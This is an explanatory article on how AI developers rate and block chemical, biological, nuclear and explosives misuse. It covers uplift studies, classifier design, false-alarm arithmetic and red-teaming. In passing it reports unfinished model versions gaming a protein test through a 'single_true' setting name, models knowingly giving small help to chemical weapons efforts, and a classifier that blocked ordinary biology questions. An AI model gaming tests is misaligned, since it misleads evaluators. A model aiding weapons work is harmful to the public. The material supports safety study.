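A model can reach a threshold and still have a low risk rating, because the threshold measures what the model could do, while the rating also accounts for its protections. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, "with substantial uncertainty". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the non-novel rating got worse in August after the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers, though none of its ratings rose above "low".

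### Why someone has to decide

The companies define their thresholds in words, but most of their tests produce numbers. No score is equivalent to "meaningful assistance", so people have to judge whether a model's scores, taken together, meet the threshold.

Rating a model takes judgement, as OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-6 Astra shows. The model passed the company's chosen mark in three of the four tests for High, but OpenAI thought two of those three might be out of date because recent models all do so well on them. It rated Astra High as a precaution and said further laboratory studies might change its mind. The four tests for Critical measured whether the model could predict the results of biological experiments, and Astra fell short in all of them. OpenAI had set the pass marks after internal discussion and, in most cases, a survey of 14 outside experts. It admitted that most of the marks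 were difficult to set.

Anthropic relies more on people's assessments when it judges whether a model has reached the CB-2 threshold. MCNAIR found that most of the case for placing Mythos 5.1 below the threshold came from exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model did not provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May.

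Such exercises need people who know the field. Anthropic ran one with Mythos 5.2 in which teams worked on a problem about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. None of the teams' reports has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing only loosely relevant research and treating small variations on existing work as new. A generalist could easily miss these failures.

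A specialist can also tell when a low score is misleading. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra got 63 percent, well below the experts' 80 percent. But it had refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as a correct answer raised its score to 90 percent. Its real ability is presumably somewhere between 63 and 90 percent. High scores can mislead too. In an older test, a model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some unfinished versions of the model worked this out from the name of a setting in the test software, which included "single_true". OpenAI has retired that test.

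Scores are hard to interpret because the same knowledge can be used to help or to harm people. When Anthropic wrote about Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, it gave the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic parts of a snake venom.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not said what higher number would have changed its decision. He argued that each model is a modest improvement on the last, but that one may eventually be a sudden advance. He was not convinced that the current tests would catch it beforehand.

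### What a test of knowledge measures

Most published scores come from written questions. OpenAI compares the model's score on each of its tests for High with a mark based on how well experts did.

| OpenAI's test | Experts' mark | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
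| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In the virology test, the model reads about an experiment, sometimes with a picture, and has to select every true statement from a list. A single wrong choice loses the mark, which partly explains why 36 virologists averaged only 22 percent. The research organisation SecureBio supplied the questions and also tests new models independently. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the latest model's score as about 61 percent. SecureBio excludes refused questions and OpenAI counts them as correct, so their figures are not directly comparable, but by either method the model scores far above the average expert.

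Astra scored below the experts' mark on published procedures and above it on unpublished ones. A model that had only memorised the literature would probably do the opposite. The two tests differ in other ways, so this is at most weak evidence, but it suggests that Astra can reason about a failed experiment it has not seen before.

Recent progress has been uneven. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra in virology but worse in molecular biology, with no sudden advance overall.

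A good score shows that a model can answer well-written questions correctly. An attacker would first have to know what to ask. They would also need materials, and suppliers of dangerous ones often check their customers. They would need equipment, somewhere to use it unnoticed, and enough practice to work without harming themselves. Each purchase and failed attempt gives the police another chance to find out. A chatbot can give advice on some of this, but it cannot do the lab work or make a supplier less suspicious.

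The companies have begun testing their models on laboratory tasks as well as knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The model had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on the results. The exercise was closer to real work than an exam is, but it was a simulation, so nothing could spill or become contaminated.

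### Experiments with people

To measure uplift directly, researchers compare how people who have a model and people who don't perform on the same task. The most informative public trial took place in a real laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave them access to either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

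Only 5.2 percent of the people with AI (four people) and 6.6 percent of those without it (five people) completed the core set of tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five individual tasks, most noticeably in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded against 55 percent, but these differences were not significant either. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

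The trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people finished that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and people with AI seemed to get further through the intermediate steps. The trial also could not show what today's models would do, or how much they would help someone with a biology degree.

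Studies on paper or at a computer have found much larger effects. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the participants were apparently not making full use of the models. Nearly 90 percent said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards.

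The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI and the internet as with the internet alone. Models first matched people with doctorates on the institute's open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024. By the end of 2025, the best models were up to 60 percent better than those people on the questions, and up to 90 percent better at advising on experiments that had gone wrong.

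Anthropic found a similar result in its own trial before releasing Claude Opus 4. Participants had to plan how someone might acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. This was one reason the company would not rule out serious uplift.

There is less evidence on experts, who matter more for novel weapons. In the exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 people in the bacteriophage group said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These estimates deserve less weight than a comparison with people who worked without the model, and the teams' reports were not very feasible.

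Together, the studies suggest that AI helps beginners much more with planning than with practical work. It is hard to know how long that will last, because laboratory trials take months to run and more months to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had released several new models by the time Hong and colleagues' results appeared.

### Chemical weapons

Both March vacancies had chemical weapons in their titles, but far less research is public on them than on biological weapons. OpenAI says it prioritizes biology because a biological attack could be worse, and that it uses its biology tests as indicators for chemistry. All ten tests in its biological and chemical assessment of GPT-6 Astra, including two it was retiring, were about biology. OpenAI is therefore judging chemical ability indirectly when it rates a model High in this category.

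This is a reasonable way to use limited time if models improve in both subjects together, but they may not. A small amount of a contagious organism can spread by itself, while a chemical attack harms only the people the substance reaches, so the attacker needs a larger quantity. Much of the difficulty is in making and handling that quantity without being poisoned or noticed. A virology exam gives little idea of how well a model could advise on any of this.

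Anthropic has published somewhat more, but not in much detail. In February it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had high levels of knowledge in both biology and chemistry, and that the older Claude Sonnet 4 was noticeably weaker. The rare-earth problem in the Mythos 5.2 exercise was presumably a harmless substitute for difficult chemistry. Of the 16 people who worked on it, 14 said they could not have finished in time without the model, though this is their own impression, as it was with the bacteriophage group.

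Anthropic has also tested whether its models are willing to help make weapons. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the company found that in some tests two models knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons.

There seems to be no public trial for chemistry like the one by Hong and colleagues. Researchers could run one with harmless substances, but they would have to choose tasks similar enough to weapons work to be informative without teaching anyone a dangerous skill. The companies may also have results that they keep private, since a list of what a model can do in this field would interest people who want to make weapons. Outsiders therefore have to take on trust much of the case that models could help make chemical weapons. A manager like the one Anthropic advertised for could gather some of the missing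 evidence inside the company, though the public might never see it.

### Explosives and the attacks of 2025

There are no published thresholds for explosives and hardly any test scores to compare with those for biology, but people who consulted chatbots have carried out real attacks.

On 1 January 2025 a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, US Army special forces soldier Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself just beforehand. Seven other people suffered minor injuries, and the hotel was largely undamaged. Police said six days later that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT while preparing the attack, asking it about explosives and where he could legally buy fireworks. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device.

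OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. That may well be true, but a chatbot can save someone hours of searching even if it provides no new facts. Livelsberger's military training also makes it hard to know what he needed to ask. The police did not show that the attack would have failed, or been less serious, without the chatbot.

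The second attack did much more damage. On 17 May 2025 a car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injuring four other people. In June, federal authorities said Bartkus had used an AI chat program to look for information about explosives, but they did not publicly name the program.

They gave this information when they arrested another man, Daniel Park, whom they accused of supplying Bartkus with materials. Investigators said Park had also stayed at Bartkus's home for about two weeks earlier that year, and that the two had experimented together. Park died in custody before trial. If the account is right, Bartkus had a supplier and collaborator as well as a chatbot, and the public evidence does not show how much the chatbot contributed.

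Both cases show that people planning attacks do ask chatbots questions. They also show why Anthropic might want an explosives specialist even though explosives do not count towards CB-1 or CB-2. Bombs are easier to make than biological weapons, and instructions circulated long before chatbots, so a model probably gives each person who asks less extra help. But many more people could act on the answer. A little uplift for many users might lead to more attacks than a lot of uplift that only a few trained biologists could use.

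The later examples Anthropic has reported are of attempted research, not attacks. They include attempts by unnamed people to use its models for work that could have led to biological weapons, according to a September 2026 WDBO report.

### Is information the hard part?

Some researchers think the companies' fears are exaggerated. Their simplest argument is that the information is already public, so a model that repeats it adds nothing. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for measuring marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine. They found that the research at the time was not good enough to establish it. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had made this comparison for biology in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published by the research organisation RAND.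 They found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were between teams with AI and teams with only the internet.

The more recent studies weaken this argument. Zhang and colleagues and the UK institute also compared AI with the internet, and found large differences. Finding a fact is only part of the work. A beginner may have to read fifty papers to learn which one applies, and may not recognise the mistake that ruined an experiment. A model can read the beginner's description of what happened, suggest a cause and answer the next question, which a library can't do even if it holds the same information.

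A better argument for the sceptics is that a lack of information was never the main obstacle. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) found that even the Soviet and American weapons programmes struggled to pass skills from one group of scientists to another. Much of what a good laboratory worker knows is tacit, meaning it is learned by practice and hard to write down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own facilities, but its attempts with biological weapons caused no known deaths. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it might have.

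Hong and colleagues' trial supports this view, since most participants failed with or without AI. Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute it in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that people have succeeded at difficult technical projects without an expert beside them, and that models can put into words much of what specialists regard as tacit. OpenAI evidently thinks this is possible too, because two of its four tests for High are about tacit knowledge.

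People disagree largely because they imagine different users. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory will probably fail even with a model's help, and an expert in a government weapons programme has colleagues to consult. A model could make the most difference to people in between, such as a chemistry graduate working alone who knows enough to follow good advice and to notice when it is wrong. Hong's trial and Zhang's study both recruited beginners, so they provide little evidence about this group.

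The companies have chosen to add protections before it is settled whether their models could help people make weapons. Unnecessary protections would mainly harm honest scientists, who would get fewer answers, but the first clear evidence that protections were needed might be an attack. That is a fair reason for caution with biological weapons, because one successful attack could kill a great many people. It is harder to apply to explosives, because any one attack could do less harm and miners, engineers and demolition crews ask about explosives every day.

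## How does a specialist's knowledge become a safeguard?

The specialist describes which kinds of help would matter most to an attacker and which are harmless. Engineers use these descriptions to train a classifier, which checks conversations automatically. Analysts investigate some of the conversations it flags, and their findings lead to changes in the descriptions. Describing harmless help takes at least as much work as describing dangerous help, because dangerous conversations are so rare that even a very accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people.

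Chlorine illustrates the process well because it was a chemical weapon in the First World War, yet waterworks and swimming pools use it every day. Anthropic doesn't publish its rules for particular chemicals, so any account of how it would treat questions about chlorine is hypothetical.

### Deciding what to protect

The specialist starts with the threat model. For chlorine, they might decide that an AI model's help would matter most at the step of turning an industrial supply into a weapon.

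An assumption at this stage can shape everything engineers build later. Anthropic consulted Deloitte Consulting and SecureBio about its threat model for known chemical and biological weapons, and drew on a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In its February risk report, Anthropic said it expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks that keep working over many questions without making the answers worse, and less about ones that work only briefly. The company admits that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out without further help, in which case it would be less confident in its protections.

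Like OpenAI, Anthropic gives biological weapons priority over chemical ones. It thinks a catastrophic chemical attack would probably require many smaller attacks, which would give others a chance to notice. A chemical weapons specialist joining the company would presumably compete with the biologists for engineers' time.

Next, the specialist turns the threat model into a policy on what the model may help with. For chlorine, it might look like this:

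| Treatment | Example of a question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | How should a swimming pool store chlorine safely? | The answer prevents accidents and is easy to find elsewhere |
| Restricted | How far would the gas spread from a leaking tank in a particular town? | Emergency planners need the answer, but an attacker could use it |
| Forbidden | How could someone use the gas to hurt people? | The purpose is plainly harmful |

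Questions like the one about the leaking tank are the hardest. The specialist might let the model explain in general terms how a heavy gas spreads, but restrict detailed calculations to customers whose work the company has checked.

Anthropic already makes exceptions of this kind for biology. In February it said that one large life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers. A few hundred other people had exemptions, not counting users of a version of Claude for classified government networks. Since November 2025 Anthropic has approved employees at large organisations individually, instead of exempting the whole organisation as it did before.

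Specialists and engineers then test what the model knows and whether it refuses when it should. The refusal test needs harmless questions as well as dangerous ones, because a model that refused everything would get full marks if all the questions were dangerous. A marking scheme for chlorine would therefore take marks off a model that refused to help the pool owner. Anthropic also sells Claude through other companies' cloud services, and regularly sends the same test questions to each service to confirm that its classifiers block the same material everywhere.

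### Turning the rules into a classifier

Anthropic uses the term "constitution" for the rules that tell a classifier's allowed content from the content the company wants to block. This is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. A language model can use the classifier's rules to write large numbers of made-up conversations, some allowed and some not, and engineers train the classifier on them. If the specialist later changes a rule, the engineers can generate new examples and retrain the classifier without asking people to label thousands of real conversations by hand.

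The rules limit how good the examples can be. If the constitution describes a chlorine attack in detail but mentions harmless uses only in passing, the classifier might learn to treat the word "chlorine" itself as a sign of danger and block pool owners' questions.

The finished classifier has to check live traffic quickly and at an acceptable cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system with two stages. In the first, a simple check called a linear probe examines the numbers that the main model computes while it reads and writes. This adds little computation, because the model has to compute those numbers anyway. If the probe flags something suspicious, the second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier and considers the question and the answer together, because a question like "How much should I add?" could be about a swimming pool or a weapon.

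The researchers compared four systems on cost, resistance to attack and how often they refused real users' requests in their first week. The two-stage system with the probe was the cheapest to run and the hardest to get past, and the researchers considered its refusal rate acceptable.

When a classifier blocks a request to one of Anthropic's Fable models, a weaker model usually answers instead, which the company calls a fallback. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's customer help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Content the user did not type can therefore trigger a fallback. A waterworks engineer could presumably do this by uploading a safety manual.

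A classifier also protects only the traffic it runs on. For eleven months Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not check contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### What happens after a flag

A blocked request may lead to an investigation. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter how a mosquito-borne virus spread and escaped the immune system. Such work can contribute to vaccines, but the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, while the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's analysts decided to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

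Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where it does not offer its models, according to its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities, but the platform's operator regained access within days.

The classifier had only the text of the request, while the analysts could also consider who was asking, where the work would happen and what else the accounts had done. This context matters even more when each request looks ordinary by itself. In another of Anthropic's cases, a buyer for Russian defence customers asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers.

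People can investigate only a small share of cases this closely. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for all kinds of violations. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 percent of the appeals. A chemist banned by mistake may therefore get the account back, though the figures don't show how many of the bans or appeals involved weapons.

Some of the hardest cases trigger few flags or none. Two researchers on state-backed projects used Claude to study and redesign toxins, and the biology classifier largely did not interfere. Their stated aims were mostly medical, but the same methods could produce harmful substances. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophic harm, and this work fell outside that purpose. The company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It concluded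 that a classifier cannot reliably detect a highly technical user's intent, and that the safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

Anthropic says it can then use what the analysts learn to change its usage policy and classifiers. By September 2026 it had launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and had investigated people who used Claude to write software for rockets, drones and other weapons. One of the duties Anthropic had advertised was helping to build detection systems for explosives.

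### Loosening Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic went through most of this process in public in the summer of 2026. When it released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions because it was still working on a classifier to separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones. The broad block let people use the model for everything else in the meantime. The alternative was to delay the whole release for weeks or months.

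The blocking frustrated many users. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, some sessions stopped in the middle of a task, and the blocking became a running joke. One person said the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution. It described harmless uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised text, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful questions and dual-use research. The new version came into use in early August and, in Anthropic's tests, reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent.

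People can now ask Fable 5 what a blood test result means, describe their symptoms or study for a biology exam with far fewer interruptions. Doctors and nurses get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also kept a "safety margin", which blocks questions that are very likely harmless but close to harmful ones. A pesticide chemist's question about toxicity could still trigger the classifier.

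The number of fallbacks fell by 85 percent, but some of those that remain are deliberate rather than mistakes. Anthropic has decided to block most toxicology, so the classifier is working as intended when an innocent toxicologist gets a fallback.

Anthropic also gave no figure for the dangerous requests that the new version misses, so the change's effect on safety is unclear. A company can reduce false alarms by making the classifier less strict, which lets more questions of every kind through. It can also make the classifier better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, which need not let through anything dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier improved in this second way, but an 85 percent fall in fallbacks could have come from either change.

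Biology seems to have caused most of the interruptions that users noticed. The technology website Noqta (2026) reports that total fallbacks on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, fell by 67 percent. If that is right, and if biology fallbacks there fell by 85 percent while the others stayed level, about four-fifths of the earlier fallbacks concerned biology.

By September, Anthropic was reporting some of its lowest false-alarm rates in biology. To disrupt organised attacks on its safeguards, it now charges customers for biology requests that a classifier blocks before the model starts to answer, including requests blocked by mistake.

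### Why most flags are false

Harmless questions need so much attention because even an accurate classifier can flag far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model, and 10 of them are dangerous. (Nobody outside the companies knows the real proportion.) A classifier that catches 99 percent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones would flag about 10 dangerous conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones.

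- Dangerous conversations flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10
- Harmless conversations flagged: 9,999,990 × 0.005 = about 50,000

Only about one in 5,000 flagged conversations is dangerous. An analyst who spent five minutes on each would need more than 4,000 hours, or over two years of full-time work, to find the ten dangerous ones.

A classifier's recall is the share of dangerous conversations it catches, which is 99 percent in this example. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct, which is only 0.02 percent. Anthropic said in its September notice for the conventional weapons post that experience of reasoning about both measures for rare categories with serious consequences would be an advantage.

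The next table shows what happens if the engineers improve one measure at a time.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Total flags for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.9 | 50,000 | About 5,050 |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 9.99 | 50,000 | About 5,010 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 9.9 | 5,000 | About 510 |
| 99% | 0.005% | 9.9 | 500 | About 50 |

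In every 100 million conversations, perfect detection would find only one more dangerous conversation, while cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% would spare 450,000 harmless ones. Reducing false alarms requires someone who knows what harmless conversations look like. A weapons expert recognises chlorine as a chemical weapon, but a chemist who has worked at a waterworks also knows that operators ask about leaks, doses and protective masks every day, and can describe those questions well enough for engineers to generate examples. This is a good reason to want someone with broad training in chemistry as well as experience of weapons.

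Knowledge of weapons is still just as necessary despite this calculation. Without that knowledge, nobody could identify the ten dangerous conversations, and missing one of them might do more harm than thousands of false alarms. The detection rate also won't stay at 99 percent without further work, because attackers try new wording when the old wording fails.

Checking in stages leaves analysts with fewer conversations to read. If a second, slower check cleared 99 percent of the false flags, about 500 would remain. But the second check would probably also clear a few dangerous conversations, and it may repeat the first check's mistakes about harmless ones.

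The number of false alarms a company can accept also depends on how it responds to a flag. A fallback gives the user only a somewhat weaker answer, so it requires less evidence than a ban.

### The nuclear classifier

Governments keep much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons secret, which was a further problem for Anthropic. In April 2024 the company began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment.

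The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It designed the list so that it could lawfully share it with Anthropic's staff while withholding the classified information behind it. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.

Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they tested the classifier on made-up conversations. Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier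 was already running on a limited amount of traffic when Anthropic announced the project on 21 August 2025.

In the tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons conversations it was meant to catch, and 96.2 percent of all its labels were correct. It raised no false alarms, which Anthropic took as a sign that it would not flag legitimate discussions.

The test included too few harmless conversations to show whether false alarms would overwhelm the classifier's reviewers. If the classifier's only mistakes were missed dangerous conversations, the published percentages imply that about 80 of the 300 conversations were harmless. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent would get all 80 right about two times in three, yet that same rate produced 50,000 false flags in the illustrative calculation.

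The classifier soon raised false alarms on real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about current affairs. Anthropic corrected these mistakes by adding a second step, which summarises several flagged conversations and reviews them together. This gave enough context to show that people were discussing the news.

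The classifier also had some success. Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running, sent Claude deliberately suspicious questions during routine tests, and the classifier flagged them. This is encouraging, but red teamers may ask more obvious questions than a careful attacker would. Anthropic did not say how many conversations the classifier flagged in real use or how many of those flags were wrong, and it does not appear to have published newer detection figures.

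Nuclear weapons have since become a lower priority in Anthropic's assessments of catastrophic risk. The company explained in February 2026 that knowledge can speed up work on chemical and biological weapons much more than work on nuclear or radiological weapons, where the main obstacle is getting the materials. It was still working with the Department of Energy on nuclear risks. Outside experts have criticised the classifier project for other reasons, but the method of sharing indicators would suit any field where a government knows more than it can publish.

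### What still needs a person

Much of the process already runs without people. Software can write the training examples, check the traffic and summarise the flags, and it is becoming very good at finding weaknesses. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its safety goals, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with outside researchers who had tried, for a reward, to get past its biological weapons classifiers.

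The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of the classifiers, making 24 pairs. The automated system matched the best human attempt in one pair and beat it in the other 23. It took one to two days, while the people took weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, in a single field. Still, a specialist who now spends days trying to trick a model could probably spend much of that time on something else.

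Anthropic also wants a system by 1 January 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement. The company will begin with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. Investigations into biology may be harder to automate, since the grant application case depended partly on interpreting a military institute's involvement.

A model could also draft the constitution, and might know more chemistry than the person who reads the draft. It could list reasons to tell an emergency planner how far a gas cloud would spread. But someone at the company still has to decide whether those reasons outweigh the risk, and answer for the decision if it goes wrong. Someone also has to deal with officials, who may share sensitive information only with people they have vetted.

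Specialists also provide an independent check. If the same model writes the rules, the training examples and the test, it can leave the same thing out of all three. The classifier might then pass the test and still block a waterworks operator who asks about a leak. A chemist who has worked at a waterworks would probably notice what was missing.

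## Does the work put weapons knowledge into the AI?

The work probably puts very little weapons knowledge into the AI. Most of what a specialist writes goes into rules, tests and classifiers, which customers can't question directly, and a model can learn to refuse a request without learning the answer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed enough about its training for outsiders to rule out that some of the specialists' knowledge reaches the models. But the models learned a great deal about weapons from public text, and would have done so without the specialists.

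### The objection

The BBC reported that some experts were alarmed by the companies' approach because it gives AI tools information about weapons, even if the tools are told not to use it. The only expert quoted in the article, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished in full, is Stephanie Hare. She asked whether it is "ever safe to use AI systems to handle sensitive chemicals and explosives information".

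Her wording is close to a line from Anthropic's advertisement that Cyber Daily quoted, about shaping "how AI systems handle sensitive chemical and explosives information". Anthropic presumably meant how Claude responds when a customer raises the subject, but out of context the line sounds like a plan to give Claude the information.

Hare asked a question and left the argument unstated. Sim, in *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Expert Amid Growing AI Safety Concerns*, came closer to stating it, warning that sharing sensitive expertise with AI systems "could unintentionally increase those risks". In full, the argument would run like this:

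1. To stop a model from helping with weapons, a specialist has to put knowledge of weapons into AI systems.
2. An AI system that holds such knowledge may reveal it, even with instructions not to.
3. The specialist's work therefore adds to the danger it is meant to reduce.

AI systems sometimes reveal what they have instructions to withhold. Users get past the instructions with jailbreaks, and anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer can consistently undo earlier protections designed to resist tampering.

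The argument's weak point is the phrase "AI systems", which covers both a chatbot and a classifier that only returns a score. The argument holds only if the knowledge ends up in a system that an outsider can query or steal.

### Where the knowledge goes

| Where it goes | Who can reach it | What could leak | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Policy staff, engineers, reviewers | Which topics worry the company, and why | Usage policies and an example of a classifier's constitution |
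| Tests | Testers and some outside experts; the model sees the questions | What a dangerous answer would contain | Scores and general descriptions |
| Classifier training data | Engineers | Made-up dangerous conversations | The method, but not the data |
| The main model's training | Any user, if the safeguards fail | Whatever the model learned | Broad categories of data |

Rules can often leave out the dangerous detail. Anthropic's staff learned from the government's list of nuclear risk indicators what a worrying conversation looks like, without learning the secrets behind it. A chemist could likewise explain which combinations of questions are suspicious without explaining how to carry out the step involved.

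Tests are more sensitive, because a marking scheme has to describe a correct answer. The model normally receives only the questions, and answering them does not change its weights. It would learn from a test only if someone later trained it on the transcript. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union about Claude Opus 5, says the company may use data from its employees' work with internal models. The summary doesn't say whether the company excludes weapons tests.

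In work on classifiers, the weapons knowledge has sometimes come from the model itself. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers got harmful documents to test their classifiers. They put questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that would answer them and had already learned enough to write the documents.

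In the same project, Anthropic did what the critics fear and deliberately put weapons material into an AI system, though the system was a research tool and not a product. The researchers fine-tuned a "canary model" on harmful documents. If it predicted a new document much better than an ordinary model did, the document was probably harmful too. The researchers eventually chose a different method.

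A leak of weapons knowledge would matter most in the main model's training. To teach a model to refuse, developers show it dangerous requests followed by refusals, so the examples need not contain any answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes training the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A specialist could help decide which requests fall within that range without explaining anything to the model. A patient attacker might still learn which details matter by noticing which questions the model refuses.

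OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that experienced professionals helped create some of the training data, and that the company may use AI-generated examples for safety and evaluation. Neither OpenAI's summary nor Anthropic's mentions weapons material, so readers can't tell from them whether a model has been trained on anything a weapons specialist wrote.

### What the models had already read

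Both companies say they trained these models on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including pages from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web. OpenAI also lists academic, patent and technical collections. A specialist who wrote a thousand pages would add less than a ten-millionth of that amount. This comparison gives a rough idea of how much the models learned without any specialist's help, though one unpublished page could matter more than many textbooks.

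Someone who objects to weapons knowledge in AI models therefore has a better case against the training data than against the job.

### Removing dangerous material before training

Developers can remove dangerous documents before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. A classifier scores each document, and the developers discard those that score above a chosen threshold.

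Chen and colleagues tried this with CBRN material. Their unfiltered model answered 33.7 percent of WMDP's questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. The filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss in other subjects. However, the unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the experiment is weak evidence about models that outscore virologists.

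O'Brien and colleagues got a stronger result with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter used a list of terms from hazardous biology and removed about 8 percent of the training documents. On one version of the test, the filtered model did no better than chance, and its unrelated abilities did not suffer. It also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology, over ten times as many as the best protections added after training.

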